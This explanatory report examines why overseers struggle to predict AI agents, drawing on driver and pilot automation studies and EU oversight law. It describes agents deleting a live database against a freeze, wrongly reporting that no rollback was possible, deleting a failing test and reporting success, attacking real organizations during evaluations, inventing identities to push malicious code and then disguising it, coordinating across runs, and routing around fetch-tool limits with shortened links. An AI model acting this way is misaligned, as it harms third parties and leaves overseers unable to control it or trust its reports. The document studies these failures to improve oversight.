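After the surprise, drivers in all groups kept their hands on the wheel more and looked away from the road less, mainly because they watched the videos less. Their ratings of trust in the steering did not fall significantly, so questionnaires alone would not have shown the change. Each driver had only about four hours with the car, and Russell and colleagues expect initial expectations to matter less with longer use.

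### Replit: an instruction that nothing enforced

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reports that the project was under a "code and action freeze" and that the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

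Lemkin knew what the limit was but was wrong about whether the agent would obey it, judging by a post in which he asked how anyone could use a tool that "ignores all orders". According to a Replit announcement carried by the aggregator PulseAugur, Replit apps had until then used a single database for development and for live customer data. SaaStr adds that the product had no mode for planning only, so the agent could do damage even while a user was only discussing ideas with it. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* notes that the company's website billed the product as "the safest place for vibe coding" (programming by describing to an AI what one wants), which can't have encouraged caution.

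After the deletion, the agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state of the project, would not work. He seems to have believed it at first, although The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin later recovered the data. According to SaaStr, the agent made the mistake because it had no access to the documentation on backups and rollbacks. An agent's statements about its own limits are therefore weak evidence, and an overseer should check them against the documentation or, better, with a test. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

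Replit responded by enforcing the limit. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the company was separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now view live data in most apps only through a read-only copy. Users of those apps no longer have to guess whether the agent will obey an instruction to leave live data alone.

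### The incidents of July 2026: a barrier that did not exist

An overseer can also rely on a limit that isn't actually enforced. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes tests of how well the company's Claude models can carry out cyberattacks. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The test environment was supposed to have no internet connection, but it had one. In six test runs, models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations.

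Anthropic states that neither it nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, knew about the open connection until the review that July. It attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular also describes the internet access as unintentional, and promises a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions. Anthropic's overseers therefore believed the limit was enforced, and told the models so as a fact in their instructions.

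Nothing the overseers routinely saw contradicted this belief. Anthropic found the six runs among 141,006, about one in 23,500, so someone who read a random thousand would have had about a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. In September, after a wider search, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in the same firm's tests. The mistaken belief had lasted about half a year.

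The overseers' mistake probably weakened other defences too. The instructions said that there was no internet access, but they didn't say which systems the model should leave alone. People who believe that a model can't reach the internet have little reason to forbid it to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). If such a claim is false, it forbids nothing and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

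In July, Anthropic said the models attacked real systems mainly because they believed everything was simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September and now thinks that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they were reckless about possible harm. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, had written that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway.

Anthropic also reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence, which gives some idea of how much an explicit limit would have helped. Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack significantly less often when clues showed that nobody had authorized it. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded malicious software to a public repository, barely changed its behaviour when it had clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. A third model had stopped by itself during the incident,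 but carried on in most of its reruns. The effect of an instructed limit thus depends on the model, and a single run in which a model behaves well is weak evidence of how it will behave in the next.

Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. With that isolation, no outside organization would have been harmed, even if Anthropic's overseers had been just as wrong about what the models would do.

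### When knowing the limits is enough

An overseer can do without predicting an agent's actions if the agent's limits are enforced and she can tolerate the harm from the worst sequence of actions they permit. Whether she can tolerate that harm doesn't depend on the agent's policy. If she relied on expected harm instead, she would need to know the policy, because she would have to multiply the harm of each sequence by the probability that the agent chooses it.

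The worst case is an especially attractive standard when disasters are rare. Suppose that losing the backups would cost the administrator's firm €200,000. If she withdraws the agent's permission to delete backups, she has to clear out the old ones herself, which takes €30 worth of her time each night. Leaving the permission in place saves money only if the agent wrongly deletes the backups less often than once in about 6,700 nights, or eighteen years. She can't establish that by watching the agent, because even one that made the mistake at exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of getting through eighteen years without making it.

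However, enforced limits make an agent less useful, and limits that prevent all harm may also leave it unable to do its job. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that, once Replit separated its databases, developers would have to move their changes into the live database by hand. Irregular argues that some security tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it understates what they could do with a model. The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own in August 2026, in which it had opened the internet connection on purpose.

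A more fundamental objection is that steps that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the server's cheaper storage erases any folder that nobody opens for 30 days. Moving a project folder there is safe as long as a backup exists, and deleting the backup is safe as long as the folder exists. An agent that does both destroys the project, though an overseer who judged each action separately would have permitted both. The Replit fix allows a similar combination. The agent may write faulty code in the development environment, where it does no damage. If a person then publishes the app, which is routine, that code runs against the live database.

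The condition above already covers this objection in principle because it concerns whole sequences, but they are hard to check. Five possible actions over twenty steps make about 95 trillion sequences, far too many to inspect. An overseer can sometimes enforce a rule about results instead. For example, the storage software could refuse any step that would leave a project with fewer than two copies, whatever the agent had done before. This works when the overseer can specify in advance which result to rule out and ordinary software can recognize it.

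When an agent can act on the open internet, nobody can put an upper limit on the harm it could do, because the worst sequence of actions it is permitted to take includes whatever strangers' computers do in response. Malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted. The harm also falls on people who never agreed to tolerate it. An overseer therefore has to close off the environment or try to predict what the agent will do.

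A capable agent may also break through a barrier. Nine days before Anthropic's report, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A barrier doesn't enforce a limit on an agent that can break it, and a model update can give an agent that ability. Overseers who rely on enforced limits therefore have to test them regularly, with agents at least as capable as the one they mean to contain. Several layers of defence help only if they don't all depend on the same untested assumption.

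### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

European law on AI oversight focuses mainly on whether overseers understand a system's limits. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that tidies a file server would probably not qualify. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

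The article's fourth paragraph requires the provider to enable overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it so that they can detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, interpret that output correctly, decide to disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

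The list in Article 14 doesn't require an overseer to forecast the system's next action. The word "unexpected" implies that the overseer expects something, but a general idea of how accurate the system normally is would be enough. Much of the wording suits a system that produces a score or a recommendation, which a person can reject before anything happens. When an agent's output is an action, such as a deletion, it may be too late to reject it. One could still argue that Article 14 requires prediction in such cases, because its first paragraph requires effective oversight, and stopping an agent after an irreversible step is not effective.

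Unlike the present list, a requirement that overseers be able to predict a system would name the actions that matter, say how far ahead overseers must foresee them, and set an acceptable rate of misses and false alarms. A provider can describe capacities and limitations in a manual, but it would have to test overseers to show that they can predict the system, for instance by freezing the task at random moments and asking them questions, as SAGAT does.

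## Drivers and pilots who knew the limits and still mispredicted the machine

A provider trying to comply with Article 14 might start by describing a system's limits to the people who oversee it. Researchers at Volvo Cars gave drivers such a description, some of them in a half-hour class, and then put an obstacle in the road that the car would not brake for. More than a quarter of these drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it.

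### Three experiments on a test track

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each employee only had to supervise a Volvo XC90 that steered itself and followed a robot-controlled car at up to 70 kilometres an hour. They could take over at any time by steering or braking. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could first see the obstacle from the top of a rise, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid it again until they had about three seconds left.

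In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car was designed to drive itself the whole way, but asked them to supervise it. The car braked for the obstacle, so nobody could crash. Only one driver had started steering before the brakes came on. More than a third had looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the second experiment, the researchers turned off the automatic braking. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their own responsibility, and if they looked away, a dashboard message reminded them to look ahead. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

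The 60 drivers in the third experiment took the class, most of them between a day and two weeks before their drive. They learned that the car does not detect objects on the road, and the class covered a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around one. Half also got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel.

| Drivers | Instruction | Reminders | Hit the dummy car | Hit the bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
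| 30 | Supervise, and override if you need to | None | Not possible, as the car braked | Not tested |
| 16 | Two-page manual on the limits | Eyes on the road | Not tested | 5 of 16 |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the limits | Eyes on the road | 3 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the limits | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers who could crash did so, or 28 per cent. The differences between the groups are not statistically significant, but the groups are small enough that a large difference could go undetected. With five crashes among 16 drivers, for example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 11 to 59 per cent. No group had both little instruction and a car that didn't brake, so we don't know how many crashes the manual and the class prevented.

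### Eyes on the obstacle, wrong forecast

Most drivers followed the reminders. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds, and all but one of the 76 drivers in the last two experiments watched the road continuously for the final two seconds. Of the nine drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it.

In interviews afterwards, 95 per cent of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One had been about to steer away from the bag but "thought the car would steer away". Another pointed out that the car had braked behind the lead car all along and had made no mistakes. But the lane had been clear for half an hour, so this record was no evidence of how the car would handle an obstacle.

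Victor and colleagues therefore call the failure cognitive. A driver has to see the threat and also predict correctly whether the car will brake or steer to avoid it. They compare the crashes to a ball that drops between two players because each leaves it to the other. In Endsley's terms, most of these drivers perceived what they needed to by the end, but their projection of what the car would do was wrong.

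A follow-up study supports this with timing data. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed videos of the same 76 drivers and noted when each first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer. They also grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle, with 46 reporting high trust, 26 low trust and four in between. All 21 drivers who crashed were in the high-trust group.

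High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before they reached the obstacle. But the median high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the median low-trust driver. At 70 kilometres an hour, that is a difference of about 16 metres. Among those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel and about half never steered. Drivers required to hold the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

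Pipkorn and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how an obstacle looks larger through the windscreen as the car approaches it. For a driver who expects to do the braking, this soon becomes a signal to act, but a driver who expects the car to brake will wait longer, because the obstacle would look the same just before the car braked.

The link with trust is weaker evidence than it looks because drivers rated their trust after the event. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag may well explain it by saying they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore describe the link as an association, not a cause.

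Inattention can't be ruled out entirely as a cause of the crashes. About 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed had paid relatively little visual attention to the road during the preceding half-hour. Several said they hadn't noticed the obstacle when it first came into view, although they were facing it, and people can look at something without seeing it. Being on a test track may also have influenced the drivers, since some said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous.

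Drivers did much better when the car told them to take over. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares the crashes with a second test-track experiment, in which the car did not need supervision but prompted drivers to resume control shortly before a hazard became visible. All took over and none collided. The comparison is rough, because the two groups had different tasks and different warning times. But a prompt to take over warns drivers that the car will not deal with what lies ahead, which is what the other drivers mispredicted.

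### How reliable operation weakens the forecast

The drivers who stared out of the side window in the first experiment were what human-factors researchers call "out of the loop". Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this state in 1995 by having people choose navigation routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that makes recommendations. When the program failed, people who had relied on it fully took longer to decide than people who had been working by hand. They had perceived the information about as well but understood it less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from working out decisions to passively following them.

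Linda Onnasch and colleagues' later meta-analysis of 18 studies found a similar trade-off in several fields, including aviation and process control. More automation improved routine performance, but operators were less aware of the situation and had more difficulty recovering when something went wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described it as an irony of automation that the better a machine works, the less prepared its supervisor is for its failures.

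A reliable agent gives its overseer little reason to watch it and little practice at predicting when it will need correcting. If it needs correcting at one step in a thousand, an overseer who always predicts that the next step will be fine is right 99.9 per cent of the time. She may go for weeks without discovering that she can't predict the exceptions.

In Volvo's second experiment, some drivers still mispredicted the car after it had already failed once. Almost a third hit the bag a quarter of an hour after the car had drifted out of its lane. They may have concluded from the drift that the car corrects its own mistakes, because it returned to its lane after 8 to 18 seconds if the driver did nothing.

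### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Airline pilots have far more training than these drivers, but they have also had trouble predicting their automation. An airliner does most of its automatic flying through the flight management system, a computer that follows the route, speed and altitude the pilots enter. How it does so depends on its mode. In one mode it might hold a chosen rate of descent, and in another hold a chosen speed and let the rate of descent vary.

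Earl Wiener, who observed crews when airlines first introduced these systems, reported that pilots kept asking what the systems were doing, why they were doing it, and what they would do next. These three questions correspond loosely to Endsley's three levels. A pilot who gets the first one wrong will probably get the third one wrong too.

Rosenkrans (2008), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, gives two descriptions of what pilots call mode confusion. The crew may believe the system is in a different mode from the one it is in, or they may know the mode but not fully understand how the system behaves in it. Only the second is a lack of general knowledge about the machine.

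Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who specialize in how people work with complex machines, did the most detailed early research on the problem. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) explains how a pilot comes to make a wrong forecast. One reason is that the same input can have different effects in different modes. On one airliner, pilots use a single display to enter either a vertical speed or the angle of the flight path, and 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same on it as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, an angle of 2.5 degrees means a descent of only about 620 feet a minute. A pilot who mistakes the display's mode can therefore be wrong about the rate of descent by a factor of four.

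The system also changes modes without a command, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude. If a pilot asks for a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its target range, the system abandons the requested rate of climb and changes to a mode that protects the speed. The display shows the new mode, but a pilot who is busy and isn't expecting a change can easily miss it and keep predicting what the aircraft would do in the old mode.

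Sarter and Woods give this account of an Airbus A320 that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore in 1990. During the approach, the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, this also put the system into a mode called "open descent". The engines went to idle, so the system had to lower the nose and descend very fast to keep up the selected speed. In this mode, it did not apply any altitude limits the crew had programmed. The crew discovered what had happened ten seconds before impact, too late for the idling engines to recover.

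Degani and Heymann's formal test looks for inputs like this one, which lead to different next states depending on something the pilot may not have noticed. But the sequence of events does not establish what the pilot believed. Sarter and Woods infer that he didn't realize how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude. He may have known the 200-foot rule and misjudged the altitude, or he may not have known the rule.

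### What Sarter and Woods's pilots could predict

Sarter and Woods first sent a questionnaire to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of these agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. So at least a fifth had been surprised by the automation but didn't report that there were parts of it they didn't understand. Pilots who had had trouble may be over-represented, since only 15 per cent replied.

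The incidents they described suggest why the system was hard to predict. In 25 reports, pilots wrote that they couldn't picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they couldn't always anticipate or understand what it did to stay on that path. Another 28 reports were about mode changes that nobody had commanded.

In one incident, air traffic control held an aircraft at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, and the crew never corrected the cruising altitude in the computer. They worked this out only after the aircraft had flown past the point where it should have started to descend. When they began the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The crew had made the error, but the system gave them little indication of its consequences until the aircraft failed to descend.

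Sarter and Woods then had 20 airline pilots fly an hour-long flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a training simulator. Fourteen had flown this kind of aircraft, for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training on it. Fewer than six of the 20 had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when the experimenters asked about unusual situations or about what the system would do next.

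Before take-off, for instance, the experimenters asked the pilots how they would abort at 40 knots. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, was on. Below 64 knots, a pilot who pulls the throttles back also has to disconnect the autothrottle, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out that step. Only five correctly predicted both main mode messages the display would show during the take-off.

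### Did they really know the limits?

A simpler explanation for all these mistakes is that the drivers and pilots had heard about the limits without really learning them. If that fully explained the mistakes, better teaching would be enough to prevent them.

In the Volvo experiments, this explanation is hard to dismiss. Anyone who is sure that a car can't detect objects on the road should conclude that it won't brake for one, so a driver who expected the car to avoid the bag either did not believe in the limit at that moment or did not think of it. One driver who crashed in the second experiment said that a driver who knows a car won't avoid such things takes the wheel, but added, "I did not know anything". This driver had received a manual that said who was responsible for the car's safety.

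Unclear teaching can't account for all the crashes. The class warned about objects, and some drivers may not have counted a stationary car as one, especially after their own car had spent half an hour responding to the car in front. But drivers who took the class hit the rubbish bag as often as the dummy car, eight times out of 30 each.

To find out whether someone lacks knowledge or fails to use it, a researcher has to test both what that person knows and whether they apply it. Sarter and Woods did this with the aborted take-off. Sixty-five per cent of the pilots did not understand how the autothrottle works during take-off. Another 15 per cent could describe it but had not applied what they knew to the situation, which they call "inert knowledge". Some pilots were unaware of their ignorance, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

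The simpler explanation accounts for much of the evidence, but it cannot explain mistakes about a machine's current state. For example, in *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience in a Tesla*, an experimenter asked a driver to turn the car's Autopilot back on. The driver had thought it was already on, then remembered turning it off. The driver obviously knew that Autopilot could be off, so a lesson about the system's limits would not have helped.

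Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* similarly says that pilots need to know where the automation gets its information, what it controls and what its targets are, but that this knowledge provides only a framework. A pilot who knows every rule for changing modes still has to keep track of the current mode and how close the aircraft is to the next mode change.

The remedy depends on the cause. A pilot who has never learned how the autothrottle works needs teaching. For a pilot who knows how it works but doesn't apply that knowledge when it is needed, Sarter and Woods recommend practice in the situations where it applies, because reciting facts about the system is not enough. The Tesla driver needed a clearer indication of whether Autopilot was on. A more thorough lesson made no clear difference to the Volvo drivers, as 31 per cent crashed after reading the manual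 and 27 per cent after taking the class. This suggests looking for remedies besides teaching, though the groups are too small to settle the question.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest designing such cars so that people do not trust them too much. All 26 low-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. But people who trust a system too little may stop using it.

### How far this applies to software agents

Someone who supervises a software agent often has more time than these drivers and pilots did. If the agent has to wait for approval, the file server's administrator can spend ten minutes on a proposed deletion and look up the agent's limits. That ought to make inert knowledge less of a problem. If the agent runs without approvals and she relies on a stop button, she may have no more time than the drivers did.

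The effect of a long good record probably applies more directly to overseeing an agent. An administrator who has approved several hundred harmless steps is much like a driver who has spent half an hour behind a well-behaved car. She can infer little from those steps about a situation that none of them involved. So if her employer tests her predictions by pausing the agent, as in SAGAT, some pauses should come in staged, unusual cases.

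The evidence from cockpits applies only partly to AI agents. Many programming agents have one setting in which they only propose a plan and another in which they carry it out, and a user can confuse the two just as a pilot confuses modes. A clear label on the screen would help. But while an airliner's display shows the active mode, a language-model agent can change its whole approach after reading a single file without any setting on the screen changing.

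## Why the plans of language-model agents are hard to predict

A pilot could in principle have learned the rule that put the aircraft at Bangalore into open descent, because engineers wrote it, but nobody wrote a rule for when a language-model agent will drop its plan. Its developers train a neural network on text and practice tasks, and then have to run it to find out how it behaves. Overseers face several difficulties in predicting what the agent will do, and solving one doesn't solve the others.

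### The same task can lead to different actions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a score, *z*, for every token that could come next. Software then converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature, and draws the next token at random according to those probabilities.

Suppose the file-server agent is about to write either "compress" or "delete", and at a temperature of 1 the odds are four to one in favour of "compress". It will write "delete" one time in five. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, so "delete" comes up about 6 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always writes "compress", although rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely.

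One randomly sampled token can change the whole run, because the model bases each later token on all the text so far. For example, once it has written "delete", it next chooses which backups to delete.

Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of the July 2026 incidents and found that runs of the same model can differ. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of its runs. An overseer who watched only one of the other runs would have thought the model harmless. Even an overseer who knew the rate and always predicted harm would have been wrong in about one run in five.

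### What the agent reads can redirect it

Even without randomness, an overseer would have to predict what the agent will find as it works, because, as Lou and colleagues point out, intermediate results change the plan. She would also have to predict how the agent will interpret what it finds, which can be harder.

In one experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the tool outputs that the model had received during its July incident, one at a time and without the earlier steps. The copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the run. The model and the outputs were the same, so the difference must have come from the earlier steps.

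An overseer who reads only the latest line of a log is in much the same position as those fresh copies. She interprets the line sensibly and expects the agent to do the same, but the agent reads it after several hours of work based on a different assumption. Another of Anthropic's models spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. An overseer could have predicted every test it ran without predicting that conclusion.

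### An instruction leaves the means open

An administrator who asks an agent for more disk space specifies a result and lets the agent choose how to get it. Simões-Marques (2026), in *From Task to Intentionality Automation*, describes how people used to delegate single steps but now manage outcomes and constraints while the agent breaks the goal into parts. The agent has to fill in whatever the administrator leaves unsaid. She may not think to tell it not to delete the only copy of something, because that seems obvious to her.

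Programming agents often carry out tasks by means the user would not have wanted. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model with a detailed rubric to judge 8,600 real sessions. In one session, a user asked an agent to update a set of tests that check whether the parts of a program work together. The agent deleted a test it had failed to update and then reported that the update was complete.

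Zhang found severe cases of such overselling in 1.8 per cent of the public sessions, and of weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9 per cent. In sessions from Zhang's own organization, Transluce, the rates were 0.1 per cent and zero. The two sets differ in their users and tasks, so the comparison doesn't show why the rates differ. But an overseer who applied one workplace's rate to another could be wrong by a factor of more than ten.

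An agent's behavior also depends on what it thinks a task is for. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) tested how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective shifted the rate substantially in the opposite direction. An overseer can therefore make an agent somewhat more predictable by stating a task's purpose, though she can't state all her preferences.

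### A forecast may have to cover hundreds of steps

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time. The time horizon is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

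In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. METR (2026) had earlier found that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew a little more than threefold a year.

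These are hours of skilled human work, and the agent itself may need more or less time. A time horizon can be roughly converted into a number of steps. If an agent makes one tool call for every three minutes of human work it replaces, a one-hour task takes 20 calls and a 27-hour task takes 540. An overseer who spent one minute on each call would need nine hours to read all 540. She may not be able to read them in time, because an agent can make its next call within seconds.

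Real work may suit such long runs less than METR's tasks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. Naam concludes that real work is far messier than the benchmarks.

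If so, overseers have fewer successful long runs to predict than METR's figures imply. But Naam's comparison is about the length of task an agent can finish successfully. An agent left alone with a longer job keeps making tool calls, and more of them will be mistakes.

### People generalize wrongly from what they have seen

Someone who watches a colleague solve a hard equation can safely assume that the colleague can add. People make similar inferences about language models, but the strengths and weaknesses of these models combine in less familiar ways. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people who saw a model get one question right or wrong then judged its chances on another.

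People generalized in consistent ways about what a model could do, but the models often did not perform as people expected. When the stakes were high, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a smaller one on the questions people chose to trust it with. GPT-4 is long out of date, and answering questions is simpler than acting over many steps, so the size of the effect may not carry over to today's agents.

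Specialists can also generalize wrongly, even from tests they designed for the purpose. Hsu and Arnesen compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did better in real use, possibly because of how they interpreted what the evaluations were testing. Anyone who had relied on the evaluations would have overestimated the trouble in real use. That is safer than underestimating it, but it could lead an overseer to halt an agent needlessly.

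### A new version changes the habits an overseer has learned

Much of what an overseer has learned about an agent's habits may no longer apply when its developer replaces the model. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of test results, reports a destructive-action rate in programming tasks of 18 to 25 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and 40 to 48 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The programming tests supplied the beginning of the model's output, so the rates in ordinary use are probably different.

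Newer models aren't always better behaved. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 slightly worse than Mythos Preview in its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. An overseer therefore can't assume an update will make an agent more careful.

An overseer may not know that the model has changed. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a session that a safety mechanism automatically switched to Claude Opus 4.8 before the agent deleted the developer's files. The switch may have contributed to the accident, in which case the developer's experience with the first model was little help in predicting what the second would do.

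### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Most of these difficulties appeared together in a test that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran in late July 2026 and disclosed in August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models had to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks in a total of 122 runs. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

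In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

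AISI's staff had opened the internet connection themselves, and no agent broke out of its test environment. They expected the agents to use the connection to download tools and did not anticipate that one would use it to deceive strangers. This was a permitted surprise, since the agent did something unexpected within limits that its overseers knew. In Anthropic's July incidents, by contrast, the overseers were wrong about a limit.

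AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence in pursuing a difficult goal and partly to the fact that nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. But some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. AISI also admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models became more capable.

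The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An overseer who forecast each run separately would have missed this influence.

AISI's monitoring gave its staff little chance to correct their forecast. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, but the staff discovered them only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

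On 31 August, Anthropic offered a preliminary explanation of both this incident and its own. It blamed operational security failures, as well as motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

Recklessness fits AISI's incident well, because the deception served the assigned challenge. The case for motivated reasoning is weaker. Anthropic based that explanation mainly on the July incidents, in which models explained away signs that contradicted their instructions. AISI's agents had internet access by design, and AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that their actions were real. Anthropic left AISI's incident for later study in the more detailed assessment it published in September.

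The two explanations have different consequences for an overseer. If an agent is reckless, she should expect it to try harmful means once the harmless ones have failed. If it also reasons in a motivated way, she can't count on it to stop when it finds evidence that it should.

However, neither explanation is enough to predict what a model will do. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier reports on its models, but its testing before release gave no warning of anything as severe as what Mythos 5 did in July. Overseers can know that a model has a tendency without knowing when it will show or what the model will do as a result.

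### Cases from ordinary use and testing

Overseers will more often meet smaller surprises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) sorts some of these into four categories. Anthropic found that they had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the July incidents. It withholds many details to protect the organizations involved, so the following account of what the overseers misjudged is partly guesswork.

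Claude has sometimes submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that models sent a false tip to police and filed visa forms during tests. Whoever ran these tests presumably knew that an agent that can browse the web can usually fill in forms. They probably misjudged the agent's plan because they did not expect it to submit the forms.

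In other cases, Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which retrieves web pages. A shortened link has a different address but leads to the same page, so a tool that checks only the address may let it through. Here the overseers seem to have misjudged a limit. They could have predicted that the agent would try to retrieve a certain page and still have been sure that it would fail.

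Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee. Overseers may have misjudged both the barrier and the agent in these cases. The barrier was weaker than it looked, and someone who knew that might still not have expected the agent to search for a way past it. Although an engineer can repair a fetch tool, a company cannot repair every weak barrier on other people's websites.

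### Do better-trained agents become easier to predict?

Most of these difficulties could plausibly fade as agents become more reliable. Dennett's intentional stance works best on a machine that pursues its goals sensibly, so an agent that reliably does what its user wants should be easier to predict than a clumsy one. The user already knows the goal and can rely on the agent to avoid anything she would obviously object to.

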